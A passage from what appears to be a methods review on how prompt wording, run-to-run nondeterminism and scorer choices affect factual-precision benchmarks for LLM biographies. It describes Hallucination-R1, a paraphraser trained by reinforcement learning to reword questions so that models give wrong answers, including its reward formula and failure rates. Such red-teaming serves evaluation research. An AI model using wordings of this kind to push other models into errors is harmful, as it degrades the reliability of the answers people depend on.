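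Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, found another fault in log-likelihood scoring. Part of the apparent difference in knowledge between models came from how familiar they were with the wording of the answers. The researchers trained one small model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so both had read the same facts. On ARC-Easy, with the questions in each model's own language, the English model led by 5.3 points. When the models wrote their own answers, both scored about 33%, though this comparison is rough because answers had to match the key exactly. But when the researchers gave each option several phrasings and scored it by the most probable one, the gaps between matched models shrank by 14% to 96%.

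Rigid scoring therefore explains many of the largest swings on multiple-choice tests, but rewording still changed the verdict on 27% of questions when people marked the answers.

### Stable rankings and a 75-point gap

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and 34 models answered every version. On average, a model gave different answers to different versions of 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

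Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 28 of the 34 did worse and one did better. Average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and fifth paraphrases, so the original wording seems to be the exception. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the original questions in training. The same could happen with biographies, because the prompt "Tell me a bio of" has been public since 2023 and a developer may have trained a model on requests with that exact wording.

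Lunardi and colleagues found that rewording benchmark questions barely changed model rankings. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed. It was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so at least 95% of pairs kept their order, leaving ties aside. But the models ranged from random guessing to 87% average accuracy, so many pairs were far enough apart that rewording was unlikely to reverse them. Each simulated test also chose a version of every question at random, which let the effects of different paraphrases cancel out. A biography template changes the request for every person in the same way, so its effects have less chance to cancel.

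Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report far larger effects in *The Wording Effect*. They used an LLM judge, so rigid scoring cannot be the whole explanation. Their software, BenchDrift, generated rewordings of 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics). A separate model discarded rewordings that changed the right answer, which left about 20 per problem. Eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters answered every version once, using greedy decoding (temperature 0).

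Thakur and colleagues give three figures for each model. The reported score is its accuracy on the original wording. A problem counts as correct in the worst case only if the model solved every version, and in the best case if it solved at least one. The gap between best and worst averaged 74.7 points over the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Microsoft's Phi-4 had a reported score of 93.4% on GSM8K, a worst case of 38.2% and a best case of 99.2%.

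### Why the worst case falls so far

The worst-case score falls automatically as rewordings are added. If each rewording independently makes a right answer wrong 5% of the time, the chance that the answer stays right through 20 of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A model with a reported score of 93.4% would then have a worst-case score of 33.5%, although no single rewording would be expected to lower its score by more than five points. Phi-4 kept 41% of its right answers through every rewording, the same result that 20 independent rewordings would produce if each made 4.4% of right answers wrong.

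The best case rises in the same way. On a four-option question, a model that made a new random guess for each of 20 rewordings would be right at least once 99.7% of the time. Mistral-7B's best case of 92.4% on MMLU, against a reported 54.8%, is therefore weak evidence that the original wording led to an underestimate of the model's knowledge.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models depend most on the wording they happen to get, because strong models lost more right answers than they gained. High starting scores explain much of that imbalance, since a model that starts at 95% can gain at most five points but can lose up to 95.

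The number of rewordings explains only part of the difference between the two studies. In a separate calculation, Thakur and colleagues found that 67.2% of problems changed verdict under at least one rewording, and that a single randomly chosen rewording changed the verdict on 30% of these, or about 20% of all problems. In the human-marked sample of Hua and colleagues, 12 templates together changed the verdict on 27%. The BenchDrift rewordings must have been individually more disruptive, the models or problems more sensitive to rewording, or both.

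Many of those rewordings did more than replace words. Some retold the problem for an artist, a farmer or a detective, and others turned it into something like a computer program. Adding whitespace turned 11.7% of right answers wrong, the lowest share for any change, and splitting the problem into a series of smaller questions turned 48.9% wrong, the highest. It is hard to see how two of the changes, "content removal" and "added ambiguity", could leave the problem's meaning unchanged.

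In one printed example of this risk, a problem gives the thickness of some books and asks for the total. The version split into smaller questions is printed only in part. The printed part contains no measurements, and Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information. If the full version also lacked them, Phi-4 was right. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no person checked the judge or the model that screened the rewordings, and they call this the most important open question about their exact numbers.

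### Stable averages and changing answers

Gains and losses can cancel out on these benchmarks, as they can across biographies. If a new template makes a model lose eight right answers and gain seven others on a 100-question benchmark, 15 verdicts change but the score falls by only one point.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate these effects by splitting the variance of a model's right and wrong answers into two parts. With a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0,

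total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

Variance between questions is high when a model always gets some right and others wrong, and variance within questions is high when changing the prompt turns right answers to the same question into wrong ones. Variance within questions made up roughly half of the total for most of the open models tested and more than 25% for the commercial ones. Each prompt was run only once, so this share also includes any randomness in the models' output, and the paper describes it as an upper limit on the effect of the prompt changes.

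This does not mean that half of a benchmark score depends on wording. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions. It always gets 700 right and 100 wrong, and it gets each of the other 200 right with a random half of the templates.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score with any template | (700 + 100) / 1,000 | 80% |
| Total variance | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Variance within questions | 0.2 × 0.25 | 0.05 |
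| Share within questions | 0.05 / 0.16 | 31% |
| Standard deviation of the score across templates | √(200 × 0.25) / 1,000 | 0.7 points |

Wording accounts for 31% of the variance in single answers, but if it affects each of the 200 questions independently, two templates would typically give scores within a point or so of each other. If a template raised or lowered results on many questions together, the scores would differ by much more.

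The effect also depends on how the prompt is changed. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models on three sets of factual questions and three sets of opinion questions, all with labelled options. For each kind of change, they calculated how often each model gave its most common answer.

| Change to the prompt | Share of versions with the most common answer |
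|---|---|
| Synonyms | 93.6% |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 93.5% |
| Spelling mistakes | 92.7% |
| Paraphrase | 91.3% |
| Layout | 80.8% |
| Option labels | 79.9% |
| Order of the options | 40.7% |

Replacing words with synonyms changed the fewest answers, and reordering the options changed by far the most. A study that combines all these changes into one figure for "prompt sensitivity" can therefore make wording look much more harmful than it is. The small effect of synonyms fits Liu and Chu's measurements of hidden states.

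### Tests on frontier models

The models in most of these studies are small or old. Romanou and colleagues included two stronger ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, in their tests on six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o paraphrased each question in three ways: by changing words, by changing the sentence structure, and without a set rule. The table gives the accuracy lost with the worst change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks.

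| Model | Paraphrases | Typing errors and similar changes to words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 points | 6.5 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 points | 9.3 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.9 points | 7.5 points |

Paraphrases generally do little harm, but GPT-5 is the exception. Romanou and colleagues ran it with very little internal reasoning, so the result may not apply to its normal use. They also warn that a language model's paraphrases may be easier for other models than a person's, because the language is more uniform.

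A single change of any type, including typing errors and stray punctuation, altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. A case counts even if only two neighbouring models swapped places. The rank correlation with the original order was still around 0.9 with extra spaces around punctuation or split words, but fell to about 0.65 with quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that rewording its benchmark prompts produced no statistically reliable change in how often four models chose to attend to a living subject before an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and two other models rejected any rewrite that changed the meaning or barely changed the wording, which left 262. With that many prompts, a shift of a few points could easily go undetected.

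*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) is the nearest equivalent to a biography test on current models. It asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet" and describe it in detail. Like a biography request, this short prompt produces a long answer. Three LLM judges counted how many of ten features, such as the creature's symmetry or way of moving, differed from those of animals on Earth. A longer description has more chances to score, so the result depends on length, much as a count of supported facts does.

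Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen repeated the test with five other wordings. A model's score typically differed by 1.2 points out of 10 between two wordings, and the median correlation between rankings was 0.75. They conclude that nobody should directly compare scores or rankings from different wordings.

Chance explains part of this, because the models wrote only 10 answers to each rewording and 30 to the original request, at a temperature of 1. The scores of a single model's answers to the original request had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points on average. This implies that chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.5 points between the original and a rewording, and about 0.6 between two rewordings. The difference for "Describe, in detail, a creature that lives on another planet" was 0.49, so there is no sign that this rewording had an effect. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than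 GPT-6 Astra with four of the six wordings and lower with two, but the gaps in those two were small enough to be chance.

Another rewording, "Picture an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth", raised the scores of all ten models, by 2.4 points on average. "Organism" covers plants and microbes as well as animals, so the two requests are not equivalent. The change of noun seems to have altered the task, which would explain why every model's score rose.

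### What carries over to biographies

The largest effects in the multiple-choice studies came from reordering or relabeling the options, which a biography request doesn't have. Exact matching is not a problem either, since an LLM judge should give "born in 1931" and "her birth in 1931" the same label. Rigid scoring remains mainly in FActScore's rule for detecting refusals.

Changes in individual answers also occur in biographies, and should be more common there because biographies are long. Each change affects the score less, however. A multiple-choice answer goes from fully right to fully wrong, whereas one changed label in a biography of 30 facts moves that person's precision by 3.3 points and the average over 500 people by less than 0.01. Worst-case figures such as Phi-4's 38.2% do not apply to average biography scores. Keeping only each person's lowest precision over 20 templates would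 also give a much lower score, but it would measure worst-case precision rather than the average that a benchmark reports.

Evaluators should be cautious for two reasons. Rewording changed the ranking of similar models even when a judge scored the answers, as the correlation of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond shows. And in AlienBench, where the score depended partly on how much the model wrote, one apparently harmless rewording moved every model's score in the same direction. F1@K also rewards longer answers, up to a point, so it may shift in the same way.

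On this evidence, one wording is probably enough to separate two chat models whose factual precision differs by ten points, provided they decline to answer about equally often. It is not enough to rank models that are one or two points apart, or to show that a model's score would hold under other wordings. For gaps between those sizes, the other benchmarks give little guidance, because none of them measures how a synonym changes the length of a biography or the number of refusals. An evaluator can find that out only by running a second template on the same models.

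## Writing a set of equivalent biography requests

An evaluator who wants to run a second template has to word the same request differently. The evaluator first decides what must stay the same in every request, then collects candidate wordings, tests whether each is equivalent to the original, discards those that are not, and freezes the list before scoring any answers.

Checking that two requests are equivalent is harder for biographies than for short questions. If two versions of "When was Marie Curie born?" both have the answer 1867, they are almost certainly the same question. But a biography request has many acceptable answers, so two requests can name the same person and still call for different lengths, facts or degrees of caution.

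### What every request must hold constant

The requests in a set should identify the person equally well, ask for the same content at the same length and in the same form, and leave the model equally free to decline. Published biography requests differ from "Tell me a bio of [name]" in all of these respects.

The request from Lee and colleagues, "Tell me a biography of the [job] [name]", includes the person's job. This distinguishes people who share a name, but it also gives the model a fact it can copy into its answer, which helps most with obscure people whose occupation it might otherwise get wrong. An evaluator whose list contains ambiguous names can add the occupation, as long as every template includes it.

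*Integrative Decoding* changes the content, length and form of the request by asking for five major achievements or contributions, each in one sentence on a new line. This leaves out birthplace, education and family. The limit of five was meant to keep answers within what the Wikipedia reference covers, since a longer answer could contain true statements that the reference doesn't mention. Llama 3 got 26.6% of these statements right with greedy decoding. That figure is not comparable with a FActScore, because the subjects were all computer scientists and each statement was scored as a whole.

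*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case of changed content. ChatGPT's biography of the footballer Adil Rami had a factual precision of 81.5% with the standard request. Jiang and colleagues then asked the model for something "tautological, obviously true and easily verifiable" about Rami, repeated several times in other words. It replied that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and is a player in a football league. They point out that a model could get a perfect score by writing "Biden is a human" ten times, so a request that raises factual precision may do so simply by asking for less information.

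Their remedy is a filter that runs after the scorer has extracted the facts and before it checks them. The filter starts from a list H of statements that are true of almost anyone in the test, such as "[name] is a person". It gives each extracted fact *c* the weight

w(c) = the smallest value of −log P(c | h) over the statements h in H

where P(c | h) is a model's estimate of how likely *c* is if *h* is true. A fact that follows from "[name] is a person" has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0. The filter then picks the set of facts with the largest total weight in which no fact implies another, so a paraphrase of an earlier fact earns nothing. This protects a benchmark against padding, but it doesn't make two requests equivalent. Five distinct achievements would pass the filter, and they would still not be a biography.

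Length limits are also common. *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection* (Piché, Milios and colleagues, 2024) requested biographies of up to four sentences. Llama 2 7B, a small chat model, made about 13.6 claims in each biography it wrote. In the 2023 FActScore study, which set no limit, ChatGPT averaged 34.7 facts per biography. The limit may explain only part of the gap, because the two studies also used different models and different methods of splitting text into claims.

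Piché and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to abstain if it was unsure. Llama 2 then declined 11% of the requests instead of 1%, and its accuracy rose from 45% to 48%. Mistral 7B still declined only 1%, and its accuracy fell from 31% to 30%. The instruction widened the accuracy gap between the models from 14 points to 18.

Asking for caution changes the task, and each model responds differently. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) told models to express uncertainty about any claim they were unsure of. On biographies, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 43.6% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 51.9% to 53.8% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Both models made about 5.5 fewer wrong statements per biography. Judging by the accuracy figures, Llama 3 also lost nearly five correct statements per biography, while Mistral lost less than one.

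The original template has no instructions about length, form or declining to answer, so the simplest rule is to leave them out of the other templates too. An evaluator could instead add the same sentence to every template, such as "Write about 150 words" or "If you don't know who this is, say so". This gives tighter control, but the scores are no longer comparable with those from the plain request, and the added sentence may suppress the differences in length or refusals that the test was meant to detect.

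### Published requests compared

The table compares published requests with the 2023 original. Where a study's exact sentence is long, the table describes it.

| Request | Used in | Equivalent to the original? | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me a bio of [name]" | Min and colleagues | Original | Nothing |
| "Write a biography of [name]" | *Self-Alignment for Factuality* | Probably | "Biography" may suggest a fuller life story |
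| "Introduce [a person] to me" | Yang and colleagues, as an example | Doubtful | An introduction may be shorter |
| "What do you know about [name]?" | *It's All Training* | No | Scope: any facts will do |
| "Tell me a biography of the [job] [name]" | Lee and colleagues | No | Hint about identity |
| A biography of up to four sentences | Piché and colleagues | No | Length |
| Five major achievements, one sentence each | *Integrative Decoding* | No | Scope, length and form |
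| Long instructions to include only confident facts, ending "Tell me a bio of [name]" | *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* | No | Caution, length and form |
| An obvious fact, repeated in other words | Jiang and colleagues | No | Almost everything |

The long instructions show why matching the final sentence is not enough. They call for brevity, caution and one fact per sentence. Their example, a six-sentence biography of Albert Einstein, suggests a length and a style. They also describe the subject as "well-known", which could make the model less likely to decline when the person is obscure.

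### Where candidate wordings come from

Writing the candidates by hand is the easiest way to control what changes. A person can replace "Tell" with "Give" and leave the other words unchanged. However, one author's sentences tend to resemble each other, so the set may cover only a small part of the ways people ask for a biography.

Language models can produce many more candidates, but these vary in quality. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had several models paraphrase the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. It accepted 98.7% of those from Qwen3-8B, but many of these were close to copies of the original. It accepted only 64.7% from the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, whose paraphrases varied much more. DeepSeek-V3's own paraphrases were nearly as varied and had a 96.4%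 acceptance rate, though it was judging its own output. The instructions asked for confusing phrasing, so a plain request for paraphrases might give better results. A person can read every candidate for a set of eight templates.

Requests collected from real users would best represent how people ask. The WildHallu test set, which Yang and colleagues used, takes only its 7,917 subjects from a million conversations between users and chatbots, but similar records could also supply wordings and show how common each one is. Real requests often include extra conditions, such as "for a school project". An evaluator would have to remove these conditions or reject the request, and removing them makes the set less typical of real use.

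A fourth approach is to search for wordings that make models fail, which was the purpose of Hallucination-R1.

### Hallucination-R1 and the worst case

Yu and colleagues trained a small model to write paraphrases of factual questions. At first, the model earned a reward for keeping the meaning and a bonus for producing paraphrases that differed from one another. Later, it earned a reward only when its paraphrase caused a second model to get a question wrong that it had answered correctly in the original wording. The reward for a successful paraphrase was

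1 + D + H

where D measures how much it differs from other paraphrases of the same question, and H is 1 if the new answer only loosely matches the right one and 2 if it is wrong. A paraphrase that changed the meaning, or left the answer correct, earned 0.

The resulting paraphrases turned many right answers wrong. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, a single paraphrase did this to 9.9% of GPT-5's right answers, and at least one of five did it to 26.0%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 40.1% and 86.7%. The models used greedy decoding. The percentages cover only questions that the model first got right, so they don't count wrong answers that a paraphrase corrected.

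In a separate test with Qwen3-8B as the answering model, gains and losses can offset each other. Four models wrote eight paraphrases of each question, and Yu and colleagues kept those that passed the meaning check.

| Source of the paraphrases | Average accuracy | Questions with every version right | Questions with at least one version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 38.3% |
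| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6% | 5.7% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.2% | 6.3% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.5% | 10.8% | 40.8% |

The paraphrases trained to cause failures lowered average accuracy by only 3.3 points compared with the cautious paraphrases from Qwen3-8B. The 6.1% figure is a worst case, like BenchDrift's, so the first column is the closest guide to how much such wordings would change a benchmark score.

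The training may also have less effect than it appears to. When Qwen2.5-7B answered TruthfulQA questions, one paraphrase from Hallucination-R1 turned 45.5% of right answers wrong, and one from DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training, turned 50.8% wrong. Dividing each figure by the share of paraphrases that kept the meaning gives about 52% for both. The same calculation gives about 47% for Qwen2.5-3B, the base model for Hallucination-R1. All three paraphrasers were given instructions that suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, and those instructions probably caused most of the wrong answers.

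Wordings found in this way show whether *some* equivalent request can make a model fail. That is useful for testing reliability, and Yu and colleagues also used the paraphrases as training data to make a model's answers more consistent. But these wordings do not show what score a benchmark would have produced if its author had written "Give" instead of "Tell". To estimate that, the evaluator needs wordings that someone might ordinarily have chosen, selected without regard to how models respond. A search also treats models unequally, because it favours wordings that cause errors in the model it trained against.

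### Testing equivalence and freezing the set

The meaning check in Hallucination-R1 is a reasonable first filter. DeepSeek-V3 had to reject any paraphrase that added a question, condition or piece of information, changed a key detail such as a name, date or number, or lost the original intent. For biography requests, these rules would exclude "the publisher [name]" and "in up to four sentences". They might still accept "Who is [name]?", which adds no condition and names the same person, even though one sentence can fully answer it.

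A swap test checks directly whether two templates are equivalent. The evaluator places a good answer to the original template under the new one and asks a reader whether it is too long, too short, incomplete or in the wrong form. The reader then judges a good answer to the new template as a reply to the original. For example, "Tell me a bio of Marie Curie" and "Who is Marie Curie?" fail the test, because a full biography is more than the second request calls for and "A physicist and chemist who won two Nobel Prizes" is too little for the first. The reader should also judge whether a reply that declines to answer is equally acceptable under both templates.

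People should make the final decision about equivalence, without seeing any model's scores. BenchDrift used a model for screening, with no human check, whereas Yu and colleagues had at least three graduate students mark each of 500 question-paraphrase pairs. For one paraphrase per question, the students accepted 83% and DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5%. The similar rates don't show that the students and the model accepted the same paraphrases. Small errors matter here because GPT-5 failed on paraphrases of only 6.2% of the questions it had answered correctly on this benchmark. If DeepSeek-V3 wrongly accepted even one paraphrase in 20, those errors could account for much of GPT-5's failure rate.

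Model outputs are a poor reason to reject a template. If a model writes 20% more for "Give me a bio of [name]" than for "Tell me a bio of [name]", discarding the first template would hide an effect of wording. A trial run on people outside the benchmark can still reveal a problem that readers missed. In AlienBench, every model's score rose when the request said "organism" instead of "creature". That was a good reason to reread the request, but the reason to reject it is that "organism" has a broader meaning.

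The evaluator then freezes the list, recording the exact text of each template, including capitals and punctuation, along with any system prompt and the way names are written. Doing this before scoring prevents the evaluator from choosing a template because it gives a favourable score. If a model's scores across eight equally valid templates vary independently around its average with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the eight will be about 1.4 points above that average. Someone who picked the template after scoring could report that gain as an improvement in the model.

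### A worked set

The following candidates start from the 2023 wording. All the commands end with a full stop, so that punctuation doesn't vary along with the words.

| Template | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tell me a bio of [name]. | Keep | It preserves the original wording, which published scores use |
| Give me a bio of [name]. | Keep | Only the verb changes |
| Write a bio of [name]. | Keep | A chat model answers in writing either way |
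| Please give me a bio of [name]. | Keep | "Please" adds no condition |
| I need a bio of [name]. | Keep | The sentence is a statement, but it calls for the same answer |
| Tell me a biography of [name]. | Doubtful | The noun may change the expected length and content |
| Could you give me a bio of [name]? | Doubtful | The question may make declining more natural |
| Who is [name]? | Reject | One sentence can be a complete answer |
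| In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [name]? | Reject | It limits length, broadens the content and makes it easier to admit ignorance |

The five templates to keep are all close to the original. An evaluator can use them to test whether an ordinary choice of verb or sentence matters, but they provide little evidence about looser requests.

"Bio" can suggest a short profile and "biography" a full life story, but this matters only if a set of requests mixes the two nouns. "Tell me a biography of [name]" and "Give me a biography of [name]" are as close in meaning as the "bio" versions are, so an evaluator could use "biography" throughout and lose only the direct comparison with the 2023 wording.

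The polite question, "Could you give me a bio of [name]?", literally asks whether the model can write a biography. Most people would understand it as a request, and a good biography answers it as well as it answers the command. But the literal wording makes "No, I don't know this person" a more natural reply, and even a few extra refusals could raise the FActScore.

Both doubtful templates are worth running, but their results should stay out of the main average. Each differs from one kept template only in the doubtful feature. The template with the doubtful noun pairs with "Tell me a bio of [name]", and the one phrased as a question pairs with "Give me a bio of [name]". Comparing lengths within the first pair and refusals within the second would show whether these doubts matter for the models in the test.

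## Separating the effect of wording from other noise

Suppose an evaluator runs "Tell me a bio of [name]." and "Give me a bio of [name]." on the same model, and the second scores one point higher. The verb may have caused the gap, but the model might also have written different biographies if given the first request twice, and the scorer might have scored the same biography differently on a second pass. The evaluator therefore needs a same-template control, in which one template is run twice and the two runs are compared as if they came from different templates, so that wording cannot cause any gap between them.

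### Identical requests, different biographies

Even with greedy decoding (temperature 0), a model's answers can vary from run to run. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test much like a biography benchmark, in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would differ more than nine times out of ten. All 1,000 answers shared their first 102 tokens, up to the place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

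The cause is rounding. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size varies with the number of other users, so the model's probabilities vary very slightly too. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one has the higher probability. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test on a smaller model.

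*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation in token probabilities across several models and types of chip. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Biographies of obscure people probably contain more tokens in this middle range, so they should vary more from run to run.

Different texts can get the same score. "Queens" and "New York City" are both correct answers for Feynman's birthplace, since Queens is part of the city. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, reran four models with greedy decoding on 902 school arithmetic problems, each in several wordings. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the verdicts changed, about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so accuracy showed no systematic shift. Other setups are less stable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier experiments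 in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, because a small early difference can change the rest of the chain. But in the rerun by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, had slightly fewer changed verdicts with reasoning on (1.7%) than with it off (2.2%).

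Some models don't allow greedy decoding. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, includes reasoning models that don't accept a temperature of 0. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature either. When the study ran GPT-5 three times on the same task, its success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for only 33 of the 43 items. With such models, an evaluator has to repeat every request and average the results.

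### Running the comparison

Faghih and colleagues ran the kind of control that a biography test needs, but with short questions. Four models answered 402 questions from three benchmarks. Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and the models answered each wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. They compared how often two answers to the same question differed in correctness when the wording was the same and when it was different. Different wordings produced more disagreement in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a model that got about 1% of the questions right.

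For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, two answers disagreed 17.2% of the time when the wording differed and 6.6% of the time when it was the same. More than a third of the disagreement between wordings can therefore be explained by repetition alone, and a comparison without the same-wording control would overstate the effect of wording. These rewordings also varied tone and sentence structure, so replacing "Tell" with "Give" should have a smaller effect relative to the noise.

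The two templates and the control need to cover the same people and use the same model version, system prompt, decoding settings and token limit. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions given to a model before the user's request. Zhao and colleagues used it to set the length of their biographies, so a difference in system prompts could easily affect the output more than a change of verb.

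The model version is harder to hold constant. *Stochastic CHAOS* warns that a provider may replace the model behind a name without announcing it. The software that runs the model matters too. Faghih and colleagues had to leave one model out of their rerun test because its original answers came from a different version of that software. If an evaluator finishes all the "Tell me" requests on Monday and starts the "Give me" requests on Tuesday, a change in the model or software between the two days will look like an effect of wording. Sending the requests for both templates and the control in random order spreads the change across all three.

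A token limit can also create a false gap between templates, because it cuts off more text when a template produces longer biographies. Reasoning models may reach the limit before they begin the biography. Amatya and colleagues found that ten of one model's 748 long answers ended during the reasoning, and they removed those prompts for every model so that all the averages covered the same prompts. For a template comparison, the limit should be high enough that almost no biography reaches it, and the evaluator should count those that do.

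### Noise from the scorer

Amatya and colleagues measured the effects of scoring while comparing five methods that train models to be more factual. They applied each method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, and gave every version 495 biography prompts from FActScore. They scored the answers with VeriScore, which uses web search results as evidence.

VeriScore produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers it scored twice. The number of claims, which is the denominator of factual precision, can therefore change before any claim is checked. When one model was evaluated twice on 64 LongFact questions, its F1@100 differed by 1.51 points, with a confidence interval from −2.05 to 5.04. A one-point gap between templates on so few prompts would therefore not show that the wording had an effect.

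The table compares the effects of scoring choices with those of training. All the figures start from the untrained model's biographies. In the first three rows, only the scoring of those biographies changes.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check claims against the person's Wikipedia article, not web search | Precision | 0.351 | 0.140 |
| Remove claims irrelevant to the request | Precision | 0.351 | 0.283 |
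| Raise K from 5 to 29 | F1@K | 0.442 | 0.331 |
| Train the model with KnowRL, the method with the largest effect on precision | Precision | 0.351 | 0.281 |
| Train the model with FactAlign, the method with the smallest | Precision | 0.351 | 0.343 |

Switching the evidence source from web search to Wikipedia lowered precision by about 20 points for every model that wrote long answers, because the articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The switch also moved two of the trained models from below the untrained one to above it in the ranking.

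The relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points because VeriScore counts any true claim as supported, even if it isn't about the person. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model replied that it might have no information about him, then explained what garden designers do, and these general statements raised its precision. For each model that wrote long answers, 178 to 223 of 490 biographies contained at least one irrelevant claim. A template could therefore raise a model's score by leading it to pad its refusals with general statements.

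The choice of K affected statistical significance as well as the scores. After relevance filtering, the FactGRPO method had a small but statistically significant gain in F1@20. Adding one more model run to the pool would have raised K to 23, and the gain was not significant at that value.

Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on whether the web evidence supported a claim 78% of the time. Where they agreed, VeriScore gave the same label 84% of the time. It was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so real precision is probably higher than the reported scores. The relevance filter had a similar bias. It was right on 99% of the claims it kept and 55% of those it removed, so the drop of 4 to 7 points is an upper limit. Both researchers judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims. The sample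 contained equal numbers of each combination of labels, so these percentages don't apply directly to an ordinary set of biographies.

None of the five training methods made the model substantially more factual. Among the models that still wrote full biographies, the evidence source, K and the judge changed the scores more than the training did. The exception was a method called FAITH, which reduced the model's biographies to about one sentence. Its F1@20 after relevance filtering fell from 0.325 to 0.036, a larger change than any scoring choice produced.

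Training a model to be factual is a far stronger intervention than changing a verb. If four of the five training methods moved biography precision by less than 2.5 points, a two-point gap between "Tell me" and "Give me" is a reason to suspect that something else changed. The most likely mistake is comparing a new template's score with a published score for the old one, because the evidence, K or judge may also differ.

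Using one scoring setup for both templates removes most of this problem, because a change that lowers both scores equally doesn't change the gap between them. Some of the problem remains because VeriScore wrongly rejects many true claims. If these are mostly obscure details, a template that elicits more such details will produce output that looks less factual than it is. A second scoring pass with different evidence can show whether the gap depends on the scorer.

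To keep the scoring equal, the evaluator should pool the biographies from both templates and the control, remove the template labels, and shuffle them. The evaluator should then score them all in one session, because search results change over time and a provider may update the judge. FActScore's judge receives only an atomic fact and the retrieved passages, so it isn't shown the template. A relevance filter needs a description of the request, but this can be the same neutral phrase, "a biography of [name]", for every answer. The evaluator should also delete openings such as "Here is a bio of", which could reveal the template.

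### Rewording the judge's instructions

Rewording the judge's instructions can change the score even when the biographies stay the same. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 33 combinations of dataset and grading task, five judge models and five wordings of each instruction, or 825 conditions in all. One wording was the original, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the other four, which people checked to make sure they kept the meaning. The temperature was almost 0.

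Fleiss' kappa, the measure of agreement, is 1 if all verdicts match and 0 if they match only as often as they would by chance. In a control with unchanged instructions, the judges graded 100 samples five times and kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the results table, although the paper's text gives 0.24. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

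The grading task closest to FActScore's is "groundedness", in which the judge rates how well a supplied text supports an answer. Judges were most consistent on this task, with an average kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.47 for correctness. Some were well above average, with Kimi-K2.5 reaching 0.90 on groundedness and GPT-oss-120B reaching 0.85 on correctness. Both tasks used a scale from 1 to 5, and Fleiss' kappa counts a change from 4 to 5 as a full disagreement. A judge that only has to label an atomic fact true or false may be more consistent, but Subasic and colleagues didn't test that task.

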